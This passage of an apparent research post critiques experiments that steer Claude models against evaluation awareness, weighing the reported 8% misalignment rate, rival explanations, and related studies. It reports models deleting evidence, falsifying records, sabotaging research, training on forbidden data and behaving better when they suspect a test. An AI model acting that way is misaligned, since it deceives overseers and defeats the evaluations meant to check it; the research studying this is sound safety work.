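|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, steering with every direction made the model mention testing less often, but most directions produced misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence or falsifying records, in only 1–5% of cases or in none. Steering with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the ten chosen ones reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots without any steering.

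*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this as its main example of a practical success. It says the steering revealed that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned about 8% of the time, but it classifies the project as control rather than understanding. These descriptions conflict, because a rate revealed by steering is a fact about the model without steering. Anthropic drew the more limited conclusion that the model's good behaviour depends partly on its awareness of being tested.

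The 8% figure is imprecise even as a measure of what steering does. Eight misaligned responses in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. The figure is also the highest result from 14 directions, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high.

To read the steered result as the model's behaviour in real use, someone has to assume that three errors are small:

steered test rate = real-use rate + a + b + c

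Here a is the error from any test awareness that survives the steering, b is the error from the steering's other effects, and c is the error from other differences between the test and real situations. If any awareness survives, a is probably negative. Both b and c can have either sign. A steered rate of 8% could come from a real-use rate of 3% plus a side effect that adds 5 percentage points, or from a real-use rate of 15% if surviving awareness lowers the rate by 7 points. The steered rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real-use rate.

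### Rival explanations for the change

Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning aloud that usually accompanies such an act. Anthropic suggests that steering may have impaired the model's thinking, or put it into a mode where it takes whatever actions are available.

The random features provide limited evidence against general damage. With ten of them, the smallest possible p-value for one direction chosen in advance is 1/11, or about 0.09. They also matched the strength of only the autoencoder features. The four directions built from prompts had varying strengths, and the files disappeared when one of these was applied. Anthropic had tuned the strengths by hand to produce the largest visible effects without badly degrading the text.

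The criterion for abnormal internal states suggests a better experiment. The researchers could record each direction's values in genuine conversations, set the direction to those values during the test instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and check that the model still reasons normally. This may be feasible, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations.

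A direction could also represent something besides test awareness. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the directions also represent ethical behaviour, but thought this unlikely because the prompts and feature labels do not mention right and wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the same confounder and also calls it an unlikely explanation for the result.

A direction can cause this problem even if it doesn't represent ethics. "Fake or suspicious content" was one of the two directions with the broadest effects when Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer, simulated conversations. Someone who stops suspecting that an email is forged is more likely to follow its instructions, for reasons unrelated to being tested. A model needs the same suspicion in real use, when a user lies to it. Much of the additional bad behaviour in these conversations was passive compliance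 with harmful instructions, which is what a loss of suspicion would produce. In one transcript, though, the model trained on forbidden user data while saying that this broke the rules, so it had not simply failed to notice the violation.

Testing for causal necessity would separate these explanations. If steering works only by removing test awareness, it should not change behaviour where that awareness is absent. The researchers could apply the same edit to harmful requests that the model already treats as real. The financial-crime scenarios come closest to this test. The model seldom mentioned being tested in them, and steering produced no bad behaviour. But these scenarios may have been unlikely to elicit bad behaviour anyway, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

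The research-sabotage scenarios suggest that test awareness was not the only thing restraining Sonnet 4.5. The model mentioned testing every time, so suppressing that awareness could have had its largest effect here, yet misaligned actions rose to only a few percent. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions more than 40% of the time, so the scenarios can elicit them. Either something else also restrained Sonnet 4.5, or the steering left much of its test awareness in place.

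It is also possible that writing "this is a test" restrains the model more than believing it. Anthropic notes that its results fit both accounts. An experiment could distinguish them by preventing the model from writing such sentences without intervening on its activations. If bad behaviour rises just as much, then writing the sentence was what restrained the model.

### Later models and a comparison with real use

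In April 2026, Anthropic included the same kind of experiment in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the card, steering against test awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Sonnet 4.5 showed similar compliance. Believing that they are being tested may mainly discourage both models from helping with misuse, or the steering may also have removed ordinary suspicion in both.

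Later reports measure test awareness without establishing how it affects behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to read the model's internal states, and a judge model found that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Measuring awareness, the proposed mediator, more accurately can't replace estimating its effect.

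Comparing tests with real use avoids much of the problem. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six models at OpenAI handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long agent tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. For these models and tasks, a good test result would not have concealed worse behaviour in use.

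Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate when the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it when the stated purpose was wrong. The relevant mediator may therefore be the model's guess about what the test measures, and a vector that suppresses only the idea of being tested could leave that guess unchanged.

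peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a result that at first seems to contradict this. In one honeypot, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt. Fable 5.1 went from 57% to 53%. But the line said that the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it gave the model a hint about the purpose as well as the fact of the test. A second line naming another purpose, such as measuring speed, would show which part mattered. The results are tentative and come from a single environment.

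Researchers can also check the steering method on a model whose behaviour in real use they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they think they are in an evaluation. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, mainly during evaluations. Steering against test awareness made the model write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt strongly indicated a test. They had built the steering vector from the model before this training, so it could not have been fitted to the behaviour it removed.

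This is direct evidence that steering can recover real-use behaviour, at least for a habit the researchers instilled. But type hints are harmless, so a vector that also reduced suspicion or ethical restraint could pass this test and still give a wrong result about falsifying records. A closer check would use several models with known differences in how they respond to harmful requests, including some that behave equally well in tests and in use. If steering made those consistent models misbehave too, its results on Sonnet 4.5 would be hard to interpret as evidence of hidden misalignment.

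The present evidence is enough for some decisions. If misaligned actions appear under steering, a developer has good reason to test the model further, whatever the mechanism turns out to be. But to put the 8% into a risk estimate, the developer needs to know how large the three errors are.
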